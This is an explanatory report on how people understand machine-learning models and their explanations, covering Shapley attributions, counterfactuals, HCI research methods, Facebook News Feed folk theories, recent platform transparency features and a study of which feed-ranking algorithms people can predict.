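# How people understand machine-learning models and the explanations they are shown: evidence from human-computer interaction and cooperative-work research

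## What explanation methods compute and what HCI and CSCW research studies

A machine-learning model is a program that derives its rules from past data. A bank, for example, can fit one to its old loan files and use it to score new applications. Hospitals, welfare agencies and social media companies also use models. Many of these models perform so many operations on their inputs that nobody can trace a single prediction by reading the code. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops methods for explaining such predictions. In this report, an *explanation* is any account of a model's behaviour that a person sees, whether a chart, a number, an example or a text.

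Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study of how people use and understand computer systems. Computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW) is the study of how groups and organisations work with and through those systems. Researchers in both fields ask what people believe about a machine-learning model, how they interpret the explanation they are shown, and what they then do.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require creditors to give reasons for refusing a loan (*Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning*, 2020). European law is less settled. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains no binding right to an explanation, whereas an official European working party read it as requiring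 explanations of specific decisions.

### One refusal, four explanations

Suppose a 45-year-old who earns £30,000 applies for a bank loan. The bank's model uses only income and age and gives her an approval probability of 0.75. The bank lends only at 0.80 or above, so it refuses her. She is an *affected person*, meaning someone a system helps make a decision about.

A *feature attribution* is a score for how much an input contributed to a prediction. Her scores would be +0.25 for income and +0.10 for age. The arithmetic below shows how both can be positive even though the bank turned her down.

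A *counterfactual explanation* names a change to the input that would have changed the outcome. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. They hold all other variables constant and look for the smallest change that produces a different result. The bank can give this explanation without disclosing how the model works. Several counterfactuals can be true of the same refusal, and Wachter and colleagues favour offering a varied set because the smallest change may involve something the person cannot alter, such as their age.

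Counterfactual explanations can also take the form of rules. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study with experts on what the GDPR demands of explanations, explained a credit refusal with a rule made up of five conditions, on the applicant's checking account, savings, assets, instalments and loan amount. A second rule stated that the applicant would be classed as good credit if the checking-account value were above 0.50 and everything else stayed the same. The values are evidently rescaled rather than in a currency, so an applicant would have to translate them before acting on them. The experts were asked, among other things, whether such an explanation would let the person contest the decision.

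Explanation by *similar examples* leaves more of the inference to the reader. The bank shows past customers who resemble the applicant and whether they repaid their loans. In a demonstration from IBM's toolkit *AI Explainability 360* (2021), a loan officer sees customers similar to one called Robert and whether they repaid, with the details that match his highlighted. The choice of customers depends on how the software measures similarity, which the officer does not see.

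The remaining option is to use a model simple enough to read directly. A *generalised additive model* (GAM) sums one curve per input:

$$\text{score} = \text{base} + f_{\text{income}}(\text{income}) + f_{\text{age}}(\text{age})$$

The officer reads the heights of the income curve at £30,000 and the age curve at 45, and adds them to the base. Here the explanation is the model itself. Attributions, counterfactuals and similar cases are usually *post hoc*: a separate method produces them for a model that already exists. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, point out that most post-hoc methods only approximate the model, and may miss unusual cases or misstate what it computes. They add that on well-structured data with meaningful inputs, readable models often predict about as well as opaque ones. Organisations still choose opaque models, sometimes for accuracy and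 sometimes because an off-the-shelf product takes less work.

A *local explanation* covers one prediction, and a *global explanation* covers the whole model's behaviour. The two GAM curves are a global explanation, and the two heights for this applicant are a local one. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) matched explanations to roles in an imagined bank: similar approved cases for the loan officer, factors to change for the rejected applicant, and a simplified copy of the entire model for the executive. The match is sensible, but it comes from reasoning about what each person ought to want, and it takes studies of real officers and applicants to find out whether they can use these explanations.

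### The Shapley calculation

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a feature-attribution method and software package that recurs throughout the human studies. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where the problem is how to divide a joint gain among players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To find one employee's share, take every possible group of the others, record how much profit rises when she joins, and form a weighted average of the rises. In a model the inputs take the place of employees and the prediction takes the place of profit:

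$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*D* is the full set of inputs, *S* is any group of them that leaves out input *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's average prediction when only the inputs in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

For the refused applicant, the average approval probability is 0.40 when neither input is known, 0.60 when only her income is known, 0.45 when only her age is known, and 0.75 when both are known. The two inputs can be ordered in two ways, and each ordering has a weight of one half.

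| Order in which the inputs become known | Income adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then age | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 | 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15 |
| Age, then income | 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30 | 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The scores of 0.25 for income and 0.10 for age sum to 0.35, the gap between her 0.75 and the average of 0.40. The income score is the average of 0.20, which income contributes when it comes first, and 0.30, which it contributes once age is known. If the model simply added an income part and an age part to reach the probability, and the two inputs were unrelated in the data, income would contribute the same amount in either order. Nobody could tell from the 0.25 alone that income's contribution depends on the order.

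Lundberg and Lee showed that only one set of additive scores meets three conditions: the scores add up to the prediction, a missing input gets a score of zero, and an input's score does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes as much as before or more. This uniqueness gives SHAP much of its authority. But *v(S)* still has to be defined, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) drew attention to how many different Shapley values the possible definitions produce for the same model.

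Most models cannot run without a value for age, so an explanation method has to supply one. It can use a fixed baseline value, average over the ages of all applicants, or average only over the ages of people who earn £30,000. Chen and colleagues show how much this choice can matter, using a linear model with height, weight and gender as inputs and a baseline of zero. A man's gender gets a score of zero when the data record "male" as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model when they record "male" as 1. Averaging over people who share the known values avoids this dependence on how gender is coded, but it gives some of the credit to correlated inputs that the model may not use.

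Adding an input that exactly repeats another can change Shapley values even when the model's predictions stay the same. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) give formulas for this change in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Suppose the bank adds year of birth to its model and the predictions don't change. By these formulas, this applicant's income score rises from 0.25 to about 0.27, while age drops from 0.10 to about 0.04 and year of birth receives another 0.04. Age now looks much less important, and the two duplicates together score less than age did alone. An auditor checking for age discrimination would get a different figure depending on whether the model included year of birth as well as age.

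### What the scores leave out

The refused applicant had two positive scores because, as Kumar and colleagues put it, Shapley values explain why a prediction differs from the average prediction. The scores correctly show that nothing counted against her compared with the average applicant, but they don't explain why her prediction was 0.75 rather than 0.80, which is what she wants to know.

Attributions also don't show a person what to do next. Kumar and colleagues give a model with a single input, *f(x)* = 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* averages zero across the population. Someone with *x* = 1 gets a prediction of 2 and an attribution of +2. Her prediction is already the function's maximum, so any change in *x* would lower it, but the positive attribution might lead her to conclude that increasing *x* would help.

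*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a limit on methods, such as SHAP, whose scores are linear (roughly, adding two models adds their scores) and sum to the gap between a prediction and the average prediction. For moderately flexible models, and without strong assumptions about the data or the training procedure, such scores don't guarantee that a user will do better than random guessing when predicting how the model would respond to a changed input. Users may still do well with a particular model, which is one reason to test them.

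An input can help a model predict an outcome without causing it. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated a subscription business so that they knew the true effect of every input. Their model predicted renewals, and the SHAP charts showed that customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew. In the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and running into one made renewal less likely. Customers who needed the product used it heavily, reported its bugs and renewed anyway. Discounts misleadingly appeared to reduce renewals because sales staff gave the largest ones to customers who were already likely to leave.

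A counterfactual avoids some of the guesswork because the method runs the model on the changed input and reports the result. But that result describes only the model. Wachter and colleagues state that their approach does not rely on knowing the causal structure of the world, so the £45,000 figure does not indicate whether a pay rise would make the applicant a better borrower.

### Beliefs, displays and decisions

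Koch and Fortes Rey, in *Combining Human-centred Explainability and Explainable AI*, use the example of an online shop that suggests a product. A technical explanation would list the inputs behind the suggestion, such as earlier purchases and other websites visited. The shopper may care more about how the product suits the current search, or whether it works with something they already bought. HCI researchers start from concerns like the shopper's and ask what the person is trying to do.

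CSCW also studies the workplace. A loan officer has colleagues, a supervisor, a queue of files and rules about who may overrule a score. The same model can end up with different roles in different offices. In *Machine Learning and the Work of the User*, an editorial in the field's journal, Harper and Randall (2024) urged researchers to study the particular ways machine learning comes to fit into real sites of collaborative work.

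A *mental model* is a person's working idea of how a system behaves, which they use to predict it. Bellotti and Edwards, in *Intelligibility and Accountability*, give the example of a thermostat. If the room is hot and the display shows a reasonable setting, an occupant who knows roughly how the parts relate can infer that the air conditioning has failed. A *folk theory* is an informal and often incomplete belief about how a system works and why, which people form by using the system and talking about it. Applicants who warn each other that the bank marks down anyone who applies twice in a month have a folk theory, whether or not it is right. The two ideas overlap, and authors do not always separate them.

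*Data representation* is the form in which people see data or a model's behaviour, such as a chart, a map, a table or a description of the training data. The applicant could see her 0.25 as a coloured bar, a decimal or the words "your income helped". She may interpret these differently, although the mathematics is the same.

Researchers use separate measures for what a person understands, feels and does. *Comprehension* is how correctly a person can answer questions about what a model did or will do. *Trust* is the confidence in the system that a person reports on a questionnaire. *Reliance* is whether the person acts on the system's output. *Overreliance* is acting on that output when it is wrong.

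One person can score very differently on comprehension, confidence in a model and reliance on it. A loan officer working through twenty files might correctly predict the model's output for eighteen, which shows high comprehension, yet rate her confidence in it at two out of seven. Because the queue is long, she might still follow its recommendation in all twenty files, including three where it was wrong. A study that used only a questionnaire would report that she was sceptical and miss that she followed the model's wrong recommendations.

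Studies have found such gaps. Liao and Varshney cite an experiment by Eiband and colleagues with a nutrition recommender, in which "placebic" explanations, which conveyed nothing useful, produced about as much trust as real ones. They also cite a finding by Buçinca and colleagues that tests in which people predict a model's output can be a poor guide to whether an explanation helps in an actual decision. One likely reason is that people pay more attention to the explanation in a test than they would at work.

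### How researchers study it

Interviews are the simplest way to find out what people believe and want to know. Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers who worked on 16 machine-learning applications, and collected more than 50 questions that users ask, in nine categories. The methods above address some of these questions. Attributions and similar cases address "why this prediction?", and counterfactuals address "how could I get a different one?" Other questions concern the training data, the model's accuracy or the proper use of its output, which neither attributions nor counterfactuals address. Interviews are limited because people may misremember what they do or may never have noticed it.

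In a *contextual inquiry*, the researcher watches people do the task and asks them about it as they work. Kaur and colleagues used this method to study data scientists and found that SHAP charts could leave them overconfident that a model was ready for use. The method reveals misreadings that people don't notice themselves, but studies that use it usually have few participants.

A *controlled experiment* assigns people to different versions of an explanation and compares the results, so that a difference can be attributed to the explanation. Dodge and colleagues compared four types of explanation for a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Statements of the form "had this attribute been different, the prediction would have changed" were more effective than global explanations at revealing that the model treated similar people of different races differently. This control makes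 experiments less realistic, since participants seldom bear the consequences of a decision.

A *field study* examines how people use a system in their ordinary work, under their usual workload and office politics. It gives the most direct evidence of what an explanation does in practice. But field studies are slow and require an organisation willing to let researchers in, and so many things vary at once that causes are hard to isolate.

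### How the field formed

Interest in explanation is older than modern machine learning. The expert systems of the late 1970s and 1980s, which applied hand-written rules to problems such as medical diagnosis, were the first to include explanation facilities. A separate line of work began with context-aware systems, which sense their surroundings and act on what they infer, for instance by rerouting a person's calls around a building. In 2001 Bellotti and Edwards, then at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, argued that such systems could not reliably infer what people intend and would have to defer to them. They called for *intelligibility*, the ability of systems to show a user "what they know, how they know it, and what they are doing about it". They also called for accountability, meaning that a system that mediates between people should keep those people answerable to each other. Their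 practical complaint was that engineers were separating the components that sense and infer from the applications that act, which left the applications without the information needed to explain the system's behaviour to the user.

By 2018, technical research on explanations and research on the people who use them were still largely separate. In *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems*, a paper at CHI, the main HCI conference, Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues mapped 289 core papers on explanation and 12,412 papers that cited them. The map placed core papers close together when later papers cited them together. Recent work on interpretable classifiers and on algorithmic fairness was developing mostly on its own, with weak links even to older research on explaining expert systems. The team selected some of the core papers by hand, so the exact clusters partly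 reflect their judgement, but an automatic grouping of the same network was largely consistent with theirs.

Liao and Varshney stated the human-centred position more fully in 2022. They argued that explainability depends on both the model and what the recipient of the explanation already knows and wants to achieve. They observed that technical researchers had often built methods on their own intuition of a good explanation, or mainly to help developers inspect models. The standard they set was "actionable understanding", meaning enough understanding for the purpose at hand.

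User studies are now numerous, but most are small and short. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 articles containing 121 user studies, of which 65 were quantitative, 20 qualitative and 36 mixed. Samples ranged from 3 to 680 people, and 81 studies had fewer than 100. The quantitative studies included 46 experiments, 22 of them on crowdsourcing platforms, where people do small paid tasks online. Only one was a field experiment, and it lasted four days. Nineteen of the 20 qualitative studies relied on interviews. Only 34 of the 121 studies reported how much participants knew about AI, so it is hard to tell who the results apply to.

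The same review counted how often researchers measured different qualities of explanations. They measured usefulness 14 times and satisfaction 10 times, but only twice measured whether users could reproduce the model's reasoning. The reviewers did not set out to cover effects on people's decisions, so the count largely omits them and does not show that researchers neglect reliance. The literature search ended in February 2024, too early to include much of the work on systems built on large language models.

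## What Facebook users believed about the News Feed

Facebook's News Feed is the list of posts that users see when they open the site. In the mid-2010s, an algorithm used close to 100,000 factors to choose those posts from everything that a user's friends and followed pages had published. The feed did not show where posts had been left out. Hundreds of millions of people used it every day with almost no explanation of how it worked, and they formed their own ideas about it.

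### Missing posts

In 2015 Eslami, Rickman and colleagues published *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, a study of 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. All but one used Facebook at least once a day. The researchers first asked participants to imagine that a friend had shared a public story with all her friends, and to say whether it would appear in their own feeds. They also asked whether participants ever missed stories, and why. Judging by the answers, 25 of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered the feed at all.

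That percentage does not describe Facebook users in general, because the sample was not random. Even a random sample of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Rader and Gray's survey of 464 users, cited in Bucher's *The algorithmic imaginary* (2016), found nearly the opposite: 75% did not think they saw everything their friends posted, and only 8% thought they did. Being asked directly may have led some of them to suspect a filter.

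The 15 participants who knew about the filter had mostly worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that they saw far more of some friends than of others, and seven reasoned that there was too much material to show. The aware participants opened Facebook 27 times a day on average, compared with seven times for the rest. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group were aware of the filter, and they mentioned the statistics Facebook gave them on how many people each post reached. Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference to awareness. Eslami and colleagues concluded that people learn about an algorithm by actively engaging with it and that seeing its output is not enough. Awareness could also lead to engagement, since someone who already suspects a filter has a reason to look for the settings.

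The team then used a program called FeedVis to show participants the posts they had been missing. For up to a week, it collected every post that a participant could have seen by visiting each friend's page, and checked which of them Facebook had placed in the participant's feed. One view listed all friends' posts in a left column and only the shown posts in a right column. Shown posts were blue in both columns, while hidden posts were white and appeared only on the left, opposite a gap. A second view grouped friends into those with almost none, about half or nearly all of their posts shown. Two further views let participants move friends and posts to the category they would have preferred.

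FeedVis displayed only the algorithm's output and gave no reason why any post was hidden, yet it changed what people believed about their friends. Eleven of the 25 unaware participants learned that they had been wrong about someone. Seven had assumed that friends who never appeared in the feed did not post, and a few thought that a friend had left Facebook. One woman had never seen a post from one friend and had always assumed that she "wasn't really that close to that person".

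These mistakes follow from the belief that the feed is complete. If Facebook shows everything, a missing post means either that the friend did not share it or that the user overlooked it. Unaware participants who thought they had missed posts blamed themselves for scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely. Some of them may have been partly right, because FeedVis counted a post as shown even if the user had not scrolled far enough to see it.

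Nineteen participants, some of whom had known about the filter, were dissatisfied or angry when they saw the hidden posts. They were most upset when the posts came from close friends and family. On average they moved 43% of their friends to a different category but only 17% of the posts. The two figures are compatible because a man may want his brother near the top without wanting to read every birthday greeting his brother sends to other people. Many hidden posts were exchanges of that kind. By the end of the session, 21 participants had come to appreciate the filter.

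### Two to six months later

The team emailed all 40 participants between two and six months after the session, and 30 replied. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the News Feed as before the study, and six were less satisfied. Twenty-one said they had started trying to influence what they saw. Thirteen had begun using the feed's settings, mostly to sort posts by date, and ten had changed how they interacted with friends, such as by being choosier about what they liked. One participant felt "less snubbed" when a post drew little response, because they now knew that many friends would not have seen it. Three used Facebook less, including the woman who had misjudged her friendship. She stopped using the site because she felt it had lied to her.

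Eslami and colleagues also report that awareness strengthened people's feeling of control, but the evidence for this is thinner. The email asked only about satisfaction and changes in use, so the finding rests on comments that people volunteered, and one of these people felt less empowered because the rules could change at any time. The question about use gave "liking" more posts and sorting by "Most Recent" as examples, which may have suggested those answers. The study had no control group, and the researchers did not check the reported changes against people's activity on the site.

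### Ten folk theories

As participants explored FeedVis, they described how they thought the algorithm worked and revised their accounts. The same group published these folk theories in 2016 in *First I "like" it, then I hide it*. The Quartz article *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious* listed all ten theories with quotations from participants.

| Theory | What its holder believes |
|---|---|
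| Personal engagement | The more you interact with a friend, the more of that friend's posts you see |
| Global popularity | Posts with many likes and comments reach more people |
| Format | Plain text reaches more people than a post with a photo or video |
| Narcissus | You see more from people who resemble you or belong to the same group |
| Original content | A photo you upload yourself travels further than one you pass on |
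| Control panel | Your settings, and the posts you hide, determine what appears |
| Loud and quiet friends | People who post constantly crowd out the others |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook is all-seeing, powerful and ultimately unknowable |
| Fresh blood | New friends appear more often |
| Randomness | Facebook picks a share of each friend's posts by chance |

A folk theory can give users ideas for changing their feeds. When the researchers asked participants how they would do this, the answers drew on only two of the ten theories, personal engagement and control panel, which both connect something the user can do to a result in the feed. The Eye of Providence theory can explain anything that appears but offers no way to change it. Eight of the 40 participants could not think of any way to change their feeds.

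A theory can be useful without being accurate. Quartz describes a 1986 study by Willett Kempton of how people think about home thermostats. Some people correctly believed that a thermostat switches the heating on and off to hold a temperature. Others wrongly thought it worked like a tap, letting more heat flow the further it was turned, but in some cases they used less energy.

Bucher studied how such beliefs affect everyday life. Between October 2014 and June 2015, Bucher searched Twitter for remarks about Facebook's algorithm, contacted 47 of the people who made them, and interviewed 25 by email. Bucher uses the term *algorithmic imaginary* for people's ideas about what algorithms are, what they should be and how they work, and for what those ideas lead people to feel and do. Kate, who ran a page for parents in her neighbourhood, posted several pictures at a time for "maximum reach", although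 people who held the format theory believed that a photo reduces reach. Lucas went out of his way to like and comment on posts that mattered to his friends, so that more people would see them. Jessa liked contradictory things to confuse the algorithm. Bucher argues that people who acted on their beliefs also helped to shape the ranking, because the algorithm learned from what users clicked and liked.

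### Why a mistaken theory can last

Michael, a 21-year-old musician whom Bucher interviewed, believed that a post had to attract likes and comments within about ten minutes or it would sink down the feed. When he released an album, he picked the day carefully and used phrases such as "this is amazing!" The announcement brought 35 plays and no downloads. Michael still thought he had become better at "playing Facebook's game". He also suspected that Facebook showed only posts that people had paid to promote, which meant he could explain any failed post without giving up his theory.

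Michael also had no good way to test his belief. A dull post gets few likes in the first ten minutes and few afterwards, even if Facebook shows it to everyone. To tell whether a post got few likes because it was dull or because Facebook showed it to fewer people, he would have had to see how the same post did under a different ranking, which Facebook didn't let users do. Facebook also changed the algorithm sometimes, so a user could attribute a failed prediction to a change.

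Some beliefs keep people from seeing the evidence against them. A woman who thinks a friend has lost interest in her has little reason to visit the friend's page, where she would find the posts missing from her News Feed. Eslami and colleagues cite earlier research on users who blocked new mothers because they thought the mothers posted too many baby pictures. In fact, the pictures were prominent because they were popular with other users. After blocking the mothers, the users could no longer see how often the mothers posted.

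### Which beliefs the studies could check

Participants could use FeedVis to check a belief about a friend. If they thought someone had stopped posting, the left-hand column showed whether that was true. They could not use it to check a belief about the ranking, because it did not include the rule that had selected the posts. The personal engagement theory at least agrees with Facebook's help pages, which Eslami and colleagues cite for the claim that the feed depended on a user's connections and activity. They had no comparable check for the format theory. The list of ten theories records what participants said, and some of the theories may well have been right.

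Interviewers may also prompt people to form beliefs. The researchers asked participants to describe aloud any patterns they noticed in FeedVis, and people can come up with a theory when asked, even if they have never thought about the subject. Several of Bucher's interviewees said they had no idea how the algorithm worked and then explained it in some detail. Bucher found them through their tweets about the algorithm, so the interviews cannot show how common such ideas were among other users.

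In *What's the Folk Theory?* (2017), French and Hancock surveyed 3,375 people to collect metaphors for the News Feed and Twitter. They used the answers of another 1,547 people to group the metaphors into underlying folk theories, then repeated the grouping with 1,597 more. A sample of that size shows more clearly which beliefs go together, but a widespread belief can still be wrong. To check, researchers have to compare it with what the system does, for example by testing whether people can predict what a feed will show.

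### When an explanation lowers confidence

Participants who learned from FeedVis that the News Feed was filtered had expected a complete feed. An explanation may affect people differently if they are satisfied with a system and already have a theory of how it works. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, tested this with the E-meter, a web page that rates how positive or negative a text is as the user types. Participants wrote at least 100 words about their own emotional experience, so they could compare the rating with what they had felt.

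The E-meter's model adds up weights for 600 words. Springer and Whittaker trained it on 6,249 short diary entries whose writers had rated their own mood, and its predictions were off by about 16 points on average on a scale from 0 to 100. One version of the page showed only a dial for the whole text, while the other also coloured each word by its weight, from green for positive to red for negative. The colours are an unusually faithful feature attribution, because the model does little more than add up the word weights.

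Twelve students tried the E-meter while thinking aloud. Those who began with the dial alone saw the coloured words afterwards. One of them had found the dial impossible to interpret and called it inaccurate and untrustworthy. After seeing the colours, this student understood that the model rated words one by one, and could explain that it had treated a friend's arrest as partly good news because the text contained "my best friend". Another student had guessed from the dial that the model compared the number of positive and negative words. This guess was nearly right, but the colours did not match what the student expected, and the student began to doubt what the paper's title calls a "solid theory".

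In a second study, Springer and Whittaker randomly assigned 41 online workers to one of the two versions. They measured *expectation violation* as the gap between how participants rated their own text and how they thought the E-meter had rated it. Among people who saw only the dial, perceived accuracy fell as this gap grew (a correlation of −0.90). Among those who saw the coloured words, the correlation was −0.18, too weak to distinguish from zero in a group of that size.

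The explanation therefore had opposite effects on different people. In the study's regression, when the E-meter agreed exactly with the writer, people who saw the coloured words rated its accuracy about 1.4 points lower than people who saw only the dial. When it missed by three points, they rated it about 1.8 points higher. The two groups' ratings were equal when it missed by between one and two points. Participants' comments suggest why. One had written "I was not thrilled" and saw that the meter counted "thrilled" as very positive, a fault the dial alone would not have shown. The same participant still thought the meter had worked well overall.

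Springer and Whittaker conclude that explanations help most when a system has done something unexpected, and can undermine confidence when it seems to be working. But lower confidence can be justified. The coloured words showed that the model ignores context, so people whose texts happened to get suitable ratings had good reason to trust it less after seeing them. People whose texts got poor ratings became more forgiving of the model, even though it had just failed them. The experiment measured how accurate the E-meter seemed, so a higher score could mean either better understanding or misplaced trust. It was also small, and nothing important depended on the rating.

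### What feeds tell users now

Platforms now disclose much more than Facebook did in 2015, partly because the law requires it. Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to set out in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. Terms and conditions are unlikely to inform people who don't suspect that a filter exists. Eslami and colleagues had already observed that help pages often fail because users do not know about them.

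Instagram, also owned by Facebook's parent company, Meta, now explains recommendations inside the app. *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes Your Algorithm, a feature that shows users an AI-written summary of the topics that influence their recommendations and lets them ask for more or less of each. It started in December 2025 with Reels, the app's short videos, and by June 2026 it also covered the main feed and the Explore page, worldwide in English. Some recommended posts carry a label naming the interest that led to them, such as "From Running". The label is a short local explanation and the summary is closer to a global one, although a list of topics leaves out everything else that affects the ranking.

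Participants in 2015 cared most about friends and family. Bell (2026) pointed out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that Your Algorithm does not let users ask for more posts from the accounts they follow. They need other settings for that, and Meta's *User Control*, updated in March 2026, lists a feed of followed accounts in reverse chronological order and another for a chosen set of favourites. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* that Instagram is also due to let American teenagers opt out of recommendations in December 2026, one of the first measures under Meta's settlement with state attorneys general.

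X, formerly Twitter, has published its ranking code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) quotes a 2023 promise by X's owner, Elon Musk, that the code would let any interested person "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". X released a new version in January 2026, and Musk said that updates would follow every four weeks, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. X's system estimates how likely a user is to take each action on a post, such as replying or liking, multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results. The weights published in August 2026 cut the weight on replies from 13.5 to 5.0, as *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes, so a 10% chance of a reply now adds 0.5 to a post's score instead of 1.35. But a user who knows the weights still doesn't know the estimates, which come from a large model trained on people's past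 behaviour, and would need both to work out what a particular feed will contain.

Research on whether users understand these newer disclosures has lagged behind the products. *Context-Aware Visualization for Explainable AI Recommendations in Social Media* (2025), a survey that came out before Your Algorithm, found that X explained its advertisements but not its recommended posts or accounts, and that Instagram did not explain recommended Reels or accounts. In *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025), a study of social media users, participants wanted short, non-technical explanations and some control over recommendations. Most had never seen such an explanation, so they could only guess that it would improve their experience.

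Instagram's announcement contains no figures on whether people understand the topic summary or on how closely it matches what drives the ranking. User satisfaction would not measure either. Springer and Whittaker cite an experiment in which people given placebo controls for a news feed became more satisfied with the feed.

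## Which feed algorithms people can predict

A researcher can test whether someone understands a feed by showing them two posts and asking which one the algorithm would rank higher. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) asked 1,250 people this question after each had studied one of 25 ranking algorithms. Some algorithms counted something in each post and sorted by the total, while others used a large language model to rate the text.

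An algorithm has *computational simplicity* if it performs few operations, and *cognitive simplicity* if a person needs little mental effort to anticipate what it will do. Researchers often simplify a model because they expect that people will then understand it. Popowski and colleagues argue that people can predict even a very complex algorithm if it follows an idea they already have.

### Three criteria

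The theory builds on an older account of how people form mental models. In that account, people notice what a system responds to, combine these observations into one picture, and apply it to new cases. Popowski and colleagues add a criterion for each step.

An algorithm is *available* if its concept comes readily to mind when people look at its output. For example, ranking by likes is available because every post shows its number of likes, but ranking by commas as a share of all punctuation is not, because hardly anyone thinks of commas when reading a feed.

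An algorithm is *compact* if people can think of it as one idea. It can have several parts if people already group them, as they group likes, replies and views under "engagement". Psychologists call this chunking. Chess experts can reconstruct a board after a brief look because they remember groups of pieces, while novices have to remember each piece. One of the 25 algorithms took a post's likes, subtracted twenty times its retweets and divided by its views. All three numbers are visible, but the algorithm isn't compact because no familiar idea combines them.

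An algorithm is *aligned* if it applies the concept as the person would. This sense of the word is unrelated to the values of AI systems. An algorithm that ranked posts by how caring they were failed this criterion. Most people know what caring means, but its classifier was only moderately accurate on political posts, so its ratings often differed from a reader's.

Ranking by severe toxicity meets all three criteria. Extreme insults stand out, people already have a concept of a toxic post, and the classifier's labels mostly match readers' judgments about which posts qualify.

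The theory holds that people can predict an algorithm accurately if and only if it meets all three criteria. Whether an algorithm meets them depends on the audience. For example, a ranking based on American hate-speech law might be a single idea to a constitutional lawyer but a confusing list of conditions to everyone else.

### What participants did

The posts came from the home feeds of many Twitter/X users, and the team used the language model GPT-4o to keep only political ones. Each post showed its text, date and numbers of likes, replies, retweets and views. Participants saw 12 posts, six that their algorithm ranked very high and six that it ranked very low, with a notice between the two groups that users would probably never see the low-ranked posts in a normal feed. Participants weren't told the algorithm's rule, but they had to study this feed for at least a minute and could add more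 posts.

They then practised on ten pairs of posts and learned after each pair whether they had chosen correctly. The test had 30 more pairs, without feedback, and guessing would score 50%. Every pair had one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth, so participants never had to judge a close case. They earned $5, plus 10 cents for each correct answer beyond 15. At the end they described how they thought the algorithm worked.

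About 50 people studied each algorithm. Five algorithms met all three criteria. They ranked posts by likes, recency, severe toxicity, writing quality and how factual the post sounded. GPT-4o rated the posts for writing quality and factual tone. The other 20 algorithms covered every remaining combination of criteria.

### Accuracy and the regression

Participants got 85% of predictions right for the five algorithms that met all three criteria and 54% for the other 20. The least predictable of the five averaged 79.6%, compared with 61.6% for the most predictable of the other 20. If the criteria were unrelated to predictability, the chance of those five taking the top five places would be 1 in 53,130. The criteria do not fully explain predictability, since participants predicted the likes algorithm significantly better than the other four that met them.

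Popowski and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, which models the odds of a correct prediction (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Let *A*, *C* and *L* stand for available, compact and aligned, each equal to 1 if an algorithm meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The estimates are:

$$\ln(\text{odds}) = -0.069 + 0.044A + 0.177C + 0.394L + 0.166AC - 0.233AL - 0.182CL + 1.826ACL$$

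This leaves out a small adjustment for the platform that recruited the participant and another for each individual.

The last term, which applies only when an algorithm meets all three criteria, is the only statistically significant one. It multiplies the odds by *e*^1.826, or 6.2, on top of the effects of the single and paired terms. The paper describes 6.2 as the odds ratio between meeting all three criteria and meeting none, but that comparison requires all seven terms, which sum to 2.192 and give an odds ratio of about 9.

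For an algorithm that meets no criteria, the odds are 0.93, which is a 48% probability of a correct prediction. For one that meets all three, the odds are 8.4 and the probability is 89%. Without the last term, it would be only 57%. The same calculation gives a probability for each combination:

| Criteria met | Number of algorithms | Example | Probability of a correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
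| All three | 5 | Severe toxicity | 89% |
| Compact, aligned | 4 | Commas as a share of punctuation | 58% |
| Available, aligned | 4 | Likes minus twenty times retweets, divided by views | 53% |
| Available, compact | 4 | Likes, with some posts moved at random | 58% |
| Aligned only | 2 | Pronouns, word length and punctuation combined | 58% |
| Compact only | 2 | Relevance to winter, loosely defined | 53% |
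| Available only | 2 | Four conservative values combined, with inaccurate ratings | 49% |
| None | 2 | Caring plus share of commas | 48% |

These probabilities can differ from the raw averages. The 54% average covers every algorithm that failed at least one criterion, whereas the 48% is for those that failed all three. The 89% is for a participant of typical ability. The raw average is lower, at 85%, partly because nobody can score above 100%, so weak participants pull the average down further than strong ones can pull it up.

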